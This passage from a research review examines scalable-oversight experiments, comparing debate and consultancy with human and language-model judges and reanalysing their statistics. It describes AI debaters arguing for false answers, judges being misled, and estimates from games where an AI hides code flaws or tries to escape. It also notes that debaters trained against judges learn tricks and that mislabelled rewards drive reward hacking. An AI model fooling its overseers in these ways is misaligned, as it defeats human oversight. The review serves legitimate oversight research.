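*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the studies using QuALITY stories, required more than a thousand hours of judging. The study began with 30 judges and kept 21. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate between models and 78% with consultancy. The test set for human judges had 153 questions. With one judgment per question under each protocol, the 95% confidence interval for that 10-point difference would be about 2 to 18 points.

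Only Liu and colleagues published an interval for the difference shown in the table below. The other intervals are calculated from the published accuracies and numbers of judgments, treating judgments as independent. The exception is the interval for Recchia and colleagues' second study, which uses the published spread of accuracy between participants. Most of the intervals don't account for repeated judges or questions, so some are probably too narrow.

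| Study and comparison | People | Judgments | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: debate and consultancy, human debaters | up to 19 | 154 and 96 | +10.5 | 0 to 21 (calculated) |
| Michael and colleagues: debate and consultancy, AI debaters | up to 19 | 87 and 76 | −2 | −15 to 10 (calculated) |
| Khan and colleagues: debate and consultancy | 21 | 153 each (assumed) | +10 | 2 to 18 (calculated) |
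| Rahman and colleagues: debate and consultancy | 68 | 448 and 448 | +10.1 | 4 to 16 (calculated) |
| Carro and colleagues: debate and consultancy | 172 | 92 and 80 | +8.9 | −6 to 24 (calculated) |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1: with and without arguments for both answers | 192 | 384 and 384 | +4 | −2 to 10 (calculated) |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2: with and without research questions | 106 | 5,088 in total | −1 | −3 to 1 (calculated) |
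| Liu and colleagues: shift towards the manipulated side | 369 | 369 | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 (published) |

Rahman and colleagues have the strongest result in favour of debate by this measure. Their judges averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each, so with an ICC of 0.05 the interval would widen only slightly, to about 3 to 17 points, even if none of the judge effects cancelled between protocols. However, their debate judges were the 51 most thoughtful members of the original panel, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the bias from that selection.

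The interval in Recchia and colleagues' second study is narrow partly because participants who saw GPT-4's answers varied much less in accuracy than the ten who worked without them (standard deviations of 4 to 6 points, compared with 12). Their accuracy probably varied less because so many of them followed GPT-4's advice. The researchers had planned for 90% power to detect an improvement of about four questions out of 48, or eight points, but in the end they could rule out an improvement of much more than one point.

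### Which disagreements chance can explain

Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when people argued but not when GPT-4 did. The two results differ by about 12.6 points, with an interval from roughly −4 to 29, so the type of debater may not have mattered. There are good reasons to think it did, such as GPT-4's poor performance as a liar, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to establish it.

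Carro and colleagues' result depends on whether one compares final accuracy or gains. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and fell slightly with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gains differ by about 19 points, with an interval from 2 to 36. But the debate group started ten points lower, and a group that starts low partly through unlucky guesses will tend to improve whatever it reads. Comparing gains therefore probably overstates the benefit of debate.

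They also found almost the same accuracy whether they tested judges on the question debated or on a related one, and suggest that the benefit carries over. Their interval for that difference runs from −15 to 13 points. Since the original gain was only 16 points, the benefit could carry over completely or mostly disappear on the related question.

The results also seem to conflict over who benefits from debate. Its advantage looked larger for judges with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' study, and for judges with false beliefs in Carro and colleagues'. Neither difference is significant, and the measures differ. Rahman and colleagues' figures compare debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues' compare accuracy before and after a debate. On that before-and-after measure, both groups of judges in Rahman and colleagues' study gained about seven points.

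Chance could explain all the differences among the table's comparisons of debate with consultancy. I exclude Khan and colleagues here because their interval rests on an assumed number of judgments. The other four comparisons have a weighted average of about 8 points in favour of debate, with an interval from 4 to 13, and their variation around it is consistent with chance (p = 0.37). But a test on four results would detect only large disagreements, and the studies used different questions and debaters, so they may not share a common effect of 8 points.

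It is harder to say whether chance explains the older null results from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges did two or three points worse with arguments than without. Michael and colleagues' result would be only about 2.3 standard errors from those figures even if the figures contained no error, and allowing for their error weakens the conflict further. The experiments also differed in many ways, including whether the judge could see the story, so the results may not conflict at all.

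Rahman and colleagues found a ten-point benefit, while Recchia and colleagues found no benefit in their second study. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the studies tested different kinds of help against different baselines. The adviser was wrong half of the time in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies but only a quarter of the time in Recchia and colleagues' study, which left fewer mistakes for any extra help to correct.

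## Putting a language model in the judge's place

Sandwiching experiments with human participants usually take several weeks to set up, and each question takes a participant tens of minutes or more. The same experiment takes a few hours if language models play every part. Artificial sandwiching, proposed in 2022, therefore replaces the non-expert with a weaker model. A small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can only read short texts might question one that has read a whole book. Researchers can then test many protocols on models and save the human participants for the promising ones.

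The main difficulty is that the two models may differ only in ability. If they have the same goal, the weaker one should just ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it, and the experiment won't test oversight. Debate avoids this because the experimenters tell one debater to argue for a wrong answer. When a single assistant has no opponent, they have to make it untrustworthy in some other way. In chess, for example, they could have a strong program occasionally recommend a random move and see whether a weaker program still learns from its advice. But a system with goals of its own could mislead its overseer much more selectively than random moves would.

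Replacing the person with a model also removes part of the problem, which is conveying what the person wants, for example when they ask an AI system for an essay. An experiment could imitate this more closely by giving the weak model a goal that the strong model can't see, then checking whether the strong model ends up pursuing it. Most experiments since 2022 have instead used questions with known answers, so they test only whether the judge can recognise a correct answer.

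### How the substitution works

The experimenter first picks a judge that is weaker than the debaters, usually by comparing their scores on standard tests. In the lease example, a small model would take the tenant's place, and two copies of a larger model would argue about whether the tenant may leave early.

The experimenter next decides what the judge will lack. They can hide the lease from the judge, or let it read the lease and rely on the difference in ability between the judge and the debaters. They can also give the debaters a tool, such as a calculator, and withhold it from the judge.

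The experimenter then assigns the positions. Unlike a person, a model can judge the same question twice without remembering the first time. The experimenter can therefore run each consultancy twice, once for each answer, instead of tossing a coin to choose which answer the consultant argues for. The experimenter can just as easily repeat a debate with the two answers in the opposite order.

Finally, a program extracts the verdict from the judge's reply and compares it with the answer key. This step can distort the result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models discuss which of two answers was better. Measured accuracy was up to 31.7 percentage points higher after discussion than in the first round. However, their software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a first-round reply, and it didn't log how often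 this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

### Giving the judge beliefs

Human judges also have opinions, and researchers have tried to give models similar ones. The simplest method is a persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a person with given traits and beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts that each described one participant in their human study, including the person's age, gender, education, type of neighbourhood, politics, and views on masks, vaccines and the origin of COVID-19.

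Carro and colleagues also intervened on models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. In three small open models, they found directions in the activations that corresponded to particular beliefs, and they limited how far the activations could move along those directions. This worked best when combined with a statement of the belief and a demographic persona. With that combination, the models gave the specific answer that fitted the assigned belief 79% of the time before any debate.

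It is hard to tell whether a model treated this way has a belief or is following an instruction. The prompts told judges to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. When the assigned belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after it read the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The models may have differed in how open they were to evidence, or in which half of the instruction they gave more weight.

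### Simulating people or replacing them

A simulated judge is a language model meant to predict a person's verdicts. A model judge is itself the intended overseer, so it only has to be accurate and hard to fool. A result that supports using a model in one of these roles can therefore count against using it in the other.

With debate, human judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%, and GPT-4o with personas up to 78.5%. The researchers see potential in persona-based judges for supervising advanced models. The higher accuracy would be useful for oversight, although it is odd that it came from prompts containing no new evidence about the claims. But the personas made GPT-4o worse at predicting what people would decide.

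The 69.8% doesn't show that plain GPT-4o is a good simulation either. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions will agree on only 58% of them if their mistakes are unrelated. Researchers have to compare verdicts question by question and check whether people and models respond the same way to a change of protocol.

Many studies describe their judge models as stand-ins for people but choose them only for being weaker than the debaters. A weaker model's weaknesses may be quite different from a person's. For example, the model might lose track of a short argument that a person would follow easily, even if it knows a relevant fact that the person has never heard.

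### The first broad study

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on far more kinds of question than any human study had. The Google DeepMind team took 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three of the datasets, including QuALITY, came with a text that only the debaters could read. Five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with nothing hidden from the judge. The ninth had questions about images, which the debaters and the judge could all see.

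In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 argued and four models judged. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge that answers without help is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, text hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
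|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When a text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest of the four. All four did better still when they could read the text. For tasks with nothing hidden, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as capable as itself. Only GPT-3.5 improved significantly, and its p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after correcting for testing four judges. This is thin evidence that debate can help a judge who is less capable than the debaters.

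Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges did poorly partly because developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. Training them to judge might produce better model judges, but it wouldn't show how an untrained person would respond to the same debates.

The study also let the AI system choose which side to argue. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. A consultant that had chosen wrongly was about as convincing as one that had chosen correctly. Adding an opponent made judges much better at catching wrong choices, but also made them reject more of the right ones.

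### Stronger judges and a different score

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how the result changes as the judge and the debaters become more capable. They gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

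They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. More capable models were better judges on three of the four datasets, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. This is encouraging because it suggests that greater capability improves a model's judging more than its lying.

Engels and colleagues estimated from the fitted curves that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 points stronger. That is barely better than chance, since guessing wins half of all debates. Their estimates for three other games, which involved hidden flaws in code, a hidden traitor and an AI system trying to escape, were much lower, at 9% to 14%, but guessing wins almost none of those games. The debate estimate is also an extrapolation, because the general ratings of their models spanned only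 274 points. And the debate results come from 20 questions per dataset, which is very few no matter how many models judge them.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the AI system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly more than 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent. Yet the judge gives the system no reason to be honest, because a lie would earn the same reward. They propose measuring how much more an AI system gains by arguing for the truth:

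$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and $p_F$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that. These come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the agent score difference (ASD) is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is zero.

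Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator for some of the stronger models. They used a related score that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Debate gave the largest advantage to the truth. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, and worse than a one-sided argument that the judge couldn't question. Asking questions apparently made the judge easier to mislead, whereas Michael and colleagues had let judges ask questions in their human debates because the questions cleared up confusion. With only one judge model, we can't tell whether the difference comes from GPT-4o-mini, the protocol or something general about models.

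### Judging answers for training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies whether a weak model judge, with no human involved, can label a stronger model's answers accurately enough to reward it in training. The stronger model writes a solution and defends it. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic, which may agree or disagree with the solution. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline, a form of open consultancy, is the same procedure without the critic.

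The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores poorly. They also reviewed some of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate in macro-F1 points | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
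|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate helped significantly in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the first three, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model being trained to produce more of them. The critic in these pairings was also better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Because the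 better critics were always paired with judges that checked, these five pairings can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether careful checking would make up for a weaker critic.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a laboratory could get most of the gain from a single critique, without later rebuttals. The size of the gain is less certain, because a simpler prompt for the judge cut it from 14.0 to 7.3 points in the first pairing. The researchers measured only the labels and didn't train a model on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) took that further step.

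### What the speed buys

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. Collecting 75,000 judgments from people would take about a century at Michael and colleagues' pace of 14 sessions a week, and seven years at the rate that Liu and colleagues recruited crowd workers.

Using a language model as the judge makes small differences measurable. Detecting an improvement from 74% to 79% takes about 1,125 verdicts per protocol, and one judge model can provide them in a single pass through the 1,152 questions in Kenton and colleagues' nine datasets. Their whole study used about five million model calls, including those for the debaters' speeches.

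They could also vary the protocol one feature at a time, which Michael and colleagues couldn't do. They tried one round instead of three, had debaters submit their first draft instead of the best of four, gave the judge worked examples, and had it reason before answering. None of these changes helped much, and reasoning first sometimes made the judge worse.

The large counts can mislead, though. Carro and colleagues' 75,000 judgments came from eight models, which is a small sample for a conclusion about weak judges in general. Asking one model the same question again adds even less information. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model at 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset. By the design-effect formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 provide about as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

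### How model judges fail

A model may have been trained on the test material. Carro and colleagues think this is probably why models did so well on their questions before reading any debate. Hiding a text from the judge doesn't always solve this, because the judge may be able to answer without it, as Kenton and colleagues warned about one of their three hidden-text datasets. Researchers can detect the problem by testing the judge without help.

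Model judges are also sensitive to the order and length of what they read. Yang and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses, then swapped the order. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, changed its verdict 32% of the time, while the much stronger MiniMax models did so 12% to 15% of the time. They also measured length bias by adding harmless filler to a response. This bias was 55% in the smallest model and about 13% in the MiniMax models.

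People have similar biases, but a single model's bias recurs across its verdicts, so collecting more of them won't average it out. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favoured the answer in one position, especially in debates. Randomising the order of the answers stops this bias from systematically helping the right or the wrong side, but the judge still makes the mistakes.

Some models abandon a correct answer after reading an argument against it. When Carro and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 without assigning it a belief, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48% after reading debates that included the case for the right answer. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, so a result from one judge model may not hold for another.

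Other judges can apply the same pressure. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and assigned them conflicting beliefs. A judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%. Seven-member panels drawn from several models improved through discussion, from 58% to 64%, but their members also had different demographic personas, so either kind of variety could explain the gain.

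## Do simulated judges give the same answers as people?

Studies with model judges can show how well one AI system supervises another. If the models' verdicts match people's closely enough, the studies can also predict what people would do. A model can match people in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The same ranking of protocols. If people are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, so is the model.
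2. The same average accuracy. Under a given protocol, people and the model are right equally often.
3. The same size of effect. Moving from consultancy to debate raises accuracy by the same amount for both.
4. The same verdict on the same item. The model picks the answer that a person would pick, even when the person would be wrong.

A team choosing which of two protocols to test on people only needs simulated judges to rank them correctly. To decide whether debate is worth its extra cost, the team also needs an accurate estimate of the size of the effect. Training a debater against a simulated judge requires a closer match to people, because the debater learns whatever wins that judge's verdicts. If the judge makes different mistakes than people do, the debater learns tricks that wouldn't work on people, and the experiment misses some tricks that would.

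In the lease example, a tenant might accept the false claim that a fitted kitchen makes a flat furnished. A model might reject that claim but lose track of which clause overrides which. Over a hundred leases, both could judge 70 correctly and still be deceived by different lies.

A model that always gave the same verdict as people would match them in all four ways, but a partial match of one kind doesn't guarantee any of the others.

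### Ranking the protocols

Khan and colleagues tested people and models on the same task, with questions about QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't read.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People and simulated judges both do best with debate and worst with no help. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgments on 47 questions. They did better with debate than with consultancy, both when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). On a larger set of 400 questions, every judge model that couldn't see the story also did better with debate than with consultancy.

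Rahman and colleagues compared five kinds of judge on claims about COVID-19: people, GPT-4o without a persona, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and two versions of GPT-4o with personas, one of which faced debaters with access to its persona. Debate beat consultancy for all five. It also beat consultancy on every type of task when Kenton and colleagues used models as judges.

Debate beats consultancy with both human and simulated judges, but this agreement is weaker evidence of their similarity than it sounds. There are only two ways to rank two protocols, so the results could easily match by chance. Consultancy is also such a weak baseline that almost any judge who benefits from a debate will do better with debate, even one that is very unlike a person.

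Models are a less reliable guide to smaller changes. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, but model judges became less accurate when they asked questions. A team that tested only models would have concluded that asking questions makes judges less accurate.

People and models may also disagree about which debaters are good. Khan and colleagues used model judges to give each debater an Elo rating, then had people judge debates in which a debater faced a copy of itself. People were about equally accurate with two of the weaker debaters, although one was rated 79 and the other −60. They were clearly more accurate with the best debater, rated 141, although it was only 62 points above the stronger of those two. The researchers infer that different things persuade people and models. This evidence is indirect because the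 experiments used different questions and accuracy isn't the same as persuasiveness.

Carro and colleagues report that debate did not outperform consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. When Claude had no assigned belief, it was right 79% of the time after debate and 77% after consultancy. People were nine points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but that difference wasn't significant either. The results don't show that people and Claude rank the protocols differently.

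### Average accuracy

Average accuracy is much less consistent. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people, GPT-4o without a persona and Qwen2.5-7B were each right about 70% of the time with debate. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were 12 points more accurate than models with debate and 24 points more accurate with consultancy. On Carro and colleagues' questions, models without an assigned belief were much more accurate than people before either had read anything.

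How human and simulated judges compare probably depends largely on what they already knew. The models were unlikely to know the answers to the QuALITY questions, for example, and without help they did no better than guessing. Khan and colleagues had also trained their human judges and kept the better ones, whereas most online studies use people with no practice. Different questions or participants could change which group does better.

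Researchers can also design an experiment in a way that brings the simulated and human averages close together. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true belief in half of the runs and a false one in the other half. Its accuracy before debate averaged 52%, close to the human average across their experiments, but was 91% with the true belief and 13% with the false one. In the main debate condition, people with true beliefs were right 62% of the time and people with false beliefs 20%.

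The models followed their assigned beliefs more closely than people followed their own. People chose the specific answer that fitted their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models. A person can doubt that supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed and still guess correctly about American policy towards them. Models answer against their assigned belief less often, so a panel of them exaggerates how much believers and sceptics disagree.

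### The size of the effect

In Khan and colleagues' study, how closely model judges matched people depended on the baseline. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both compared with no help, but by 10 points for people and 22 points for models compared with consultancy.

Whether the models match people also depends on how the improvement is measured. Replacing consultancy with debate cut people's error rate from 22% to 12% and the models' from 46% to 24%. The match is good when measured by the share of mistakes removed, which is a little under half in both cases. It is not good when measured in percentage points, because the error rate fell by 10 points for people and 22 for the models.

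Chance could also explain part of the mismatch. The model figures come from 47 questions, so the model gap has a standard error of up to 10 points. With an error that large, the difference between 22 points and 10 is only about 1.2 standard errors. The match at 28 points is just as uncertain, and the human score without help came from a separate experiment with 24 questions.

The way Khan and colleagues prepared the arguments may have widened the gap for models. The debaters and consultants wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the judges, picked the one it found most persuasive. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer therefore presented the draft most likely to fool a model, and no opponent rebutted it. Model judges became less accurate with consultancy as the number of drafts increased. Human judges read the same arguments, but nobody had selected them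 for their effect on people. If people had picked the drafts, human accuracy with consultancy might have been lower than 78%.

Rahman and colleagues' results show that a model can match people's accuracy under one protocol and still give a different estimate of that protocol's advantage over another. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was within a point of people's with debate, but with consultancy it was right about 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 19 points for the model and 10 for people.

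The human advantage in that study came partly from debate, which raised people's accuracy by about seven points, and partly from consultancy, which lowered it slightly because accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views. When people with mainstream views started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, they kept it only 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. A good simulation would have to reproduce both the benefit of debate and these differences in how easily a consultant misleads people.

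### Whether people gain and models don't

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's judgments but, in most settings, doesn't help weaker models as much. In their main debate condition, people's accuracy rose significantly, by 16 points (p = 0.028), while most of their models showed no significant improvement and some got worse.

A significant result for people and a non-significant one for a model don't show that the two differ. The human result comes from 92 people. Two other groups also read debates and gave individual verdicts before discussing them with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people who later talked to other people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 who later talked to models. Neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the standard that counts a model as not having gained would also count these two groups as not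 having gained.

Combining the three groups gives a better estimate. Of 324 people, 58 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (95% interval 5 to 16). The evidence that people benefit is therefore stronger than the p-value of 0.028 suggests, but the gain is probably smaller than 16 points because the main group's initial accuracy was unusually low.

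The third group also allows a closer comparison with models, because each person in it joined a discussion with two models, one assigned a true belief and the other a false one. The people and the models all judged the debate alone first. After the discussion, the two models' average accuracy had risen about 13 points, from 53% to 66%, while the people's had risen about 4. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but it goes against the paper's conclusion.

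Starting accuracy complicates the other comparisons. A judge who is already right 85% of the time has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. The change in accuracy after a debate is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,f - a\,l$$

where $a$ is the accuracy before the debate, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects and $l$ is the share of right answers that the judge abandons. The table gives these shares for people and for the five proprietary models without an assigned belief, calculated from the published rates of switching.

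| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three groups combined | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

People abandoned a larger share of their right answers than any of these models did. Their accuracy still rose overall because about half of their initial answers were wrong. If a group that started at 85% accuracy corrected and abandoned answers at the same rates as these people, its accuracy would fall by about 8 points, more than Claude's did. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because people who knew more would hold on to more of their right answers. The models' correction rates are rough,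 since each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct.

Assigning beliefs to the simulated judges lowers their starting accuracy to about 50%, which removes this problem, but the results then differ between models. Accuracy rose from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o. Both gains were significant and close to the gain for people. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by less than two points on average.

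GPT-5.2's average combines two large changes in opposite directions. With debate, its accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when it was assigned true beliefs and fell from 17% to 6% when it was assigned false ones. Debate moved the model further towards whatever the researchers had told it to believe, and Claude showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Among people, debate raised accuracy in both belief groups. GPT-5.2 may have followed its assigned role more closely as the debate gave it more material.

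The three small open models did worst, partly because the order of the arguments affected their answers. Without an assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 74% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, it was right 83% of the time when the case for the true answer came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B scored 68% and 27% in the same two orders. Much of the loss comes from favouring whichever side speaks first, so averaging the two orders exaggerates how much debate misleads these models. Claude showed no such effect. Khan and colleagues found little of this bias in people judging debates.

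In these results, how closely a model matched people depended on the model. A team that used a single model to predict how people would respond could have reached almost any conclusion, depending on which one it picked.

### Verdict by verdict

Two judges who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. For a person who is right with probability $p_h$ and a model that is right with probability $p_m$, on questions with two options, the rate of agreement would then be

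$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_h\,p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they actually agree, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

measures how much they agree beyond that. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used this measure, called error consistency, to compare people with image-recognition networks. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the judges always agree. When both judges are equally accurate, it equals the correlation between their mistakes.

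In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the accuracies of people (70.1%) and GPT-4o without a persona (69.8%) give an expected agreement of 58.0%. They actually agreed on 67.9% of the claims, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.679 - 0.580}{1 - 0.580} \approx 0.24$$

The 95% interval is about 0.13 to 0.34, assuming the 448 sessions are independent. The accuracies and the agreement rate imply the following pattern for every 100 claims.

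| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 16 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 14 |

People were wrong on 30 claims. GPT-4o was wrong on 14 of those and on a similar number of other claims. If a laboratory trained a debater against this judge, more than half of the judge's errors would be on claims that people got right.

With personas, GPT-4o's accuracy under debate rose to between 77% and 79%, but it agreed with people only 66.1% of the time. At those accuracies, agreement would be about 61% even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the error consistency is only about 0.12 or 0.13. GPT-4o repeated about 30% of people's mistakes with a persona, compared with 47% without one. The drop could be due to chance, but the share would probably have risen if the personas captured how these people think.

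The result for sceptics is especially discouraging because the personas were meant to imitate such people. After debate, GPT-4o agreed with sceptical judges on 70.4% of claims without a persona, and on 64.8% with a persona that matched the sceptic's views and background. That difference could also be due to chance.

With consultancy, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people on only 52.2% of claims. People were right 60% of the time, so a model that was right 50% to 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, would agree with them on 50% to 54% of claims. The 52.2% figure therefore gives no sign that GPT-4o and people made the same mistakes. Personas did raise agreement under consultancy, to 64.7%.

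The figure may be low because GPT-4o trusted the consultant less than people did. The published breakdown implies that people sided with the consultant in 73% of sessions. Two judges who each sided with the same consultant 73% of the time would agree on 61% of claims even if their judgments were otherwise unrelated. So either GPT-4o sided with the consultant less often than people did, or the consultants in its sessions didn't always argue for the same side as those in the human sessions.

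Some of the judges' agreement in debates may also come from the arguments rather than from any similarity between the judges. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates their human judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A weak argument for the right answer can mislead two judges who think differently, so an error consistency of 0.24 could overstate how well GPT-4o imitates people.

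### How often people agree with each other

An error consistency of 0.24 might also be as high as anyone could expect. If two people who judged the same COVID-19 claim agreed only 68% of the time, GPT-4o would be as good a stand-in for one of them as another person. Rahman and colleagues compared people only with models, so their results don't show how often two people agree. At the earlier estimate of $3.90 a session, having a second person judge a debate on each of the 448 claims would cost about $1,750.

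Results from other tasks show how much this comparison can matter. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with a similar chance-corrected score on two datasets of human ratings. On the first, the best model scored 0.75 against people, while people scored 0.92 against each other, which leaves the model considerable room for improvement. On the second, the best model scored 0.62 and people only 0.56, so the model agreed with people slightly better than they agreed among themselves, even though its score was lower than on the first dataset.

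People can also differ a great deal within one study. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how people and vision models group shapes. Error consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 and averaged 0.49, so a single pair would have given a very poor estimate of how alike people are. This is a reason to collect verdicts from many pairs of judges, though vision tasks can't supply a benchmark for debate.

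A high raw agreement rate is hard to interpret without such a benchmark. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier work in which strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But choosing between two answers is a different task from deciding a contested fact. A judge can also reach 80% mainly by getting the easy cases right, while debate matters most in cases where people are likely to be misled.

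### Confidence

Oversight may also use a judge's confidence, for example to decide which verdicts need a second opinion. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were underconfident after debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, yet was more than 98% confident both times.

Carro and colleagues found that people were more likely to be right when they were confident. Among those who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. In panels of models with assigned beliefs, the models were more confident in answers that matched those beliefs. Models with false beliefs were therefore more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so keeping only their confident verdicts would have lowered accuracy.

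People aren't consistent in their confidence either. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident after both protocols, as were Michael and colleagues' judges. Khan and colleagues capped confidence at 95%, selected their judges carefully, and used different questions from Rahman's team. A simulation tuned to match one group's confidence could be wrong about another's.

### Scoring speeches

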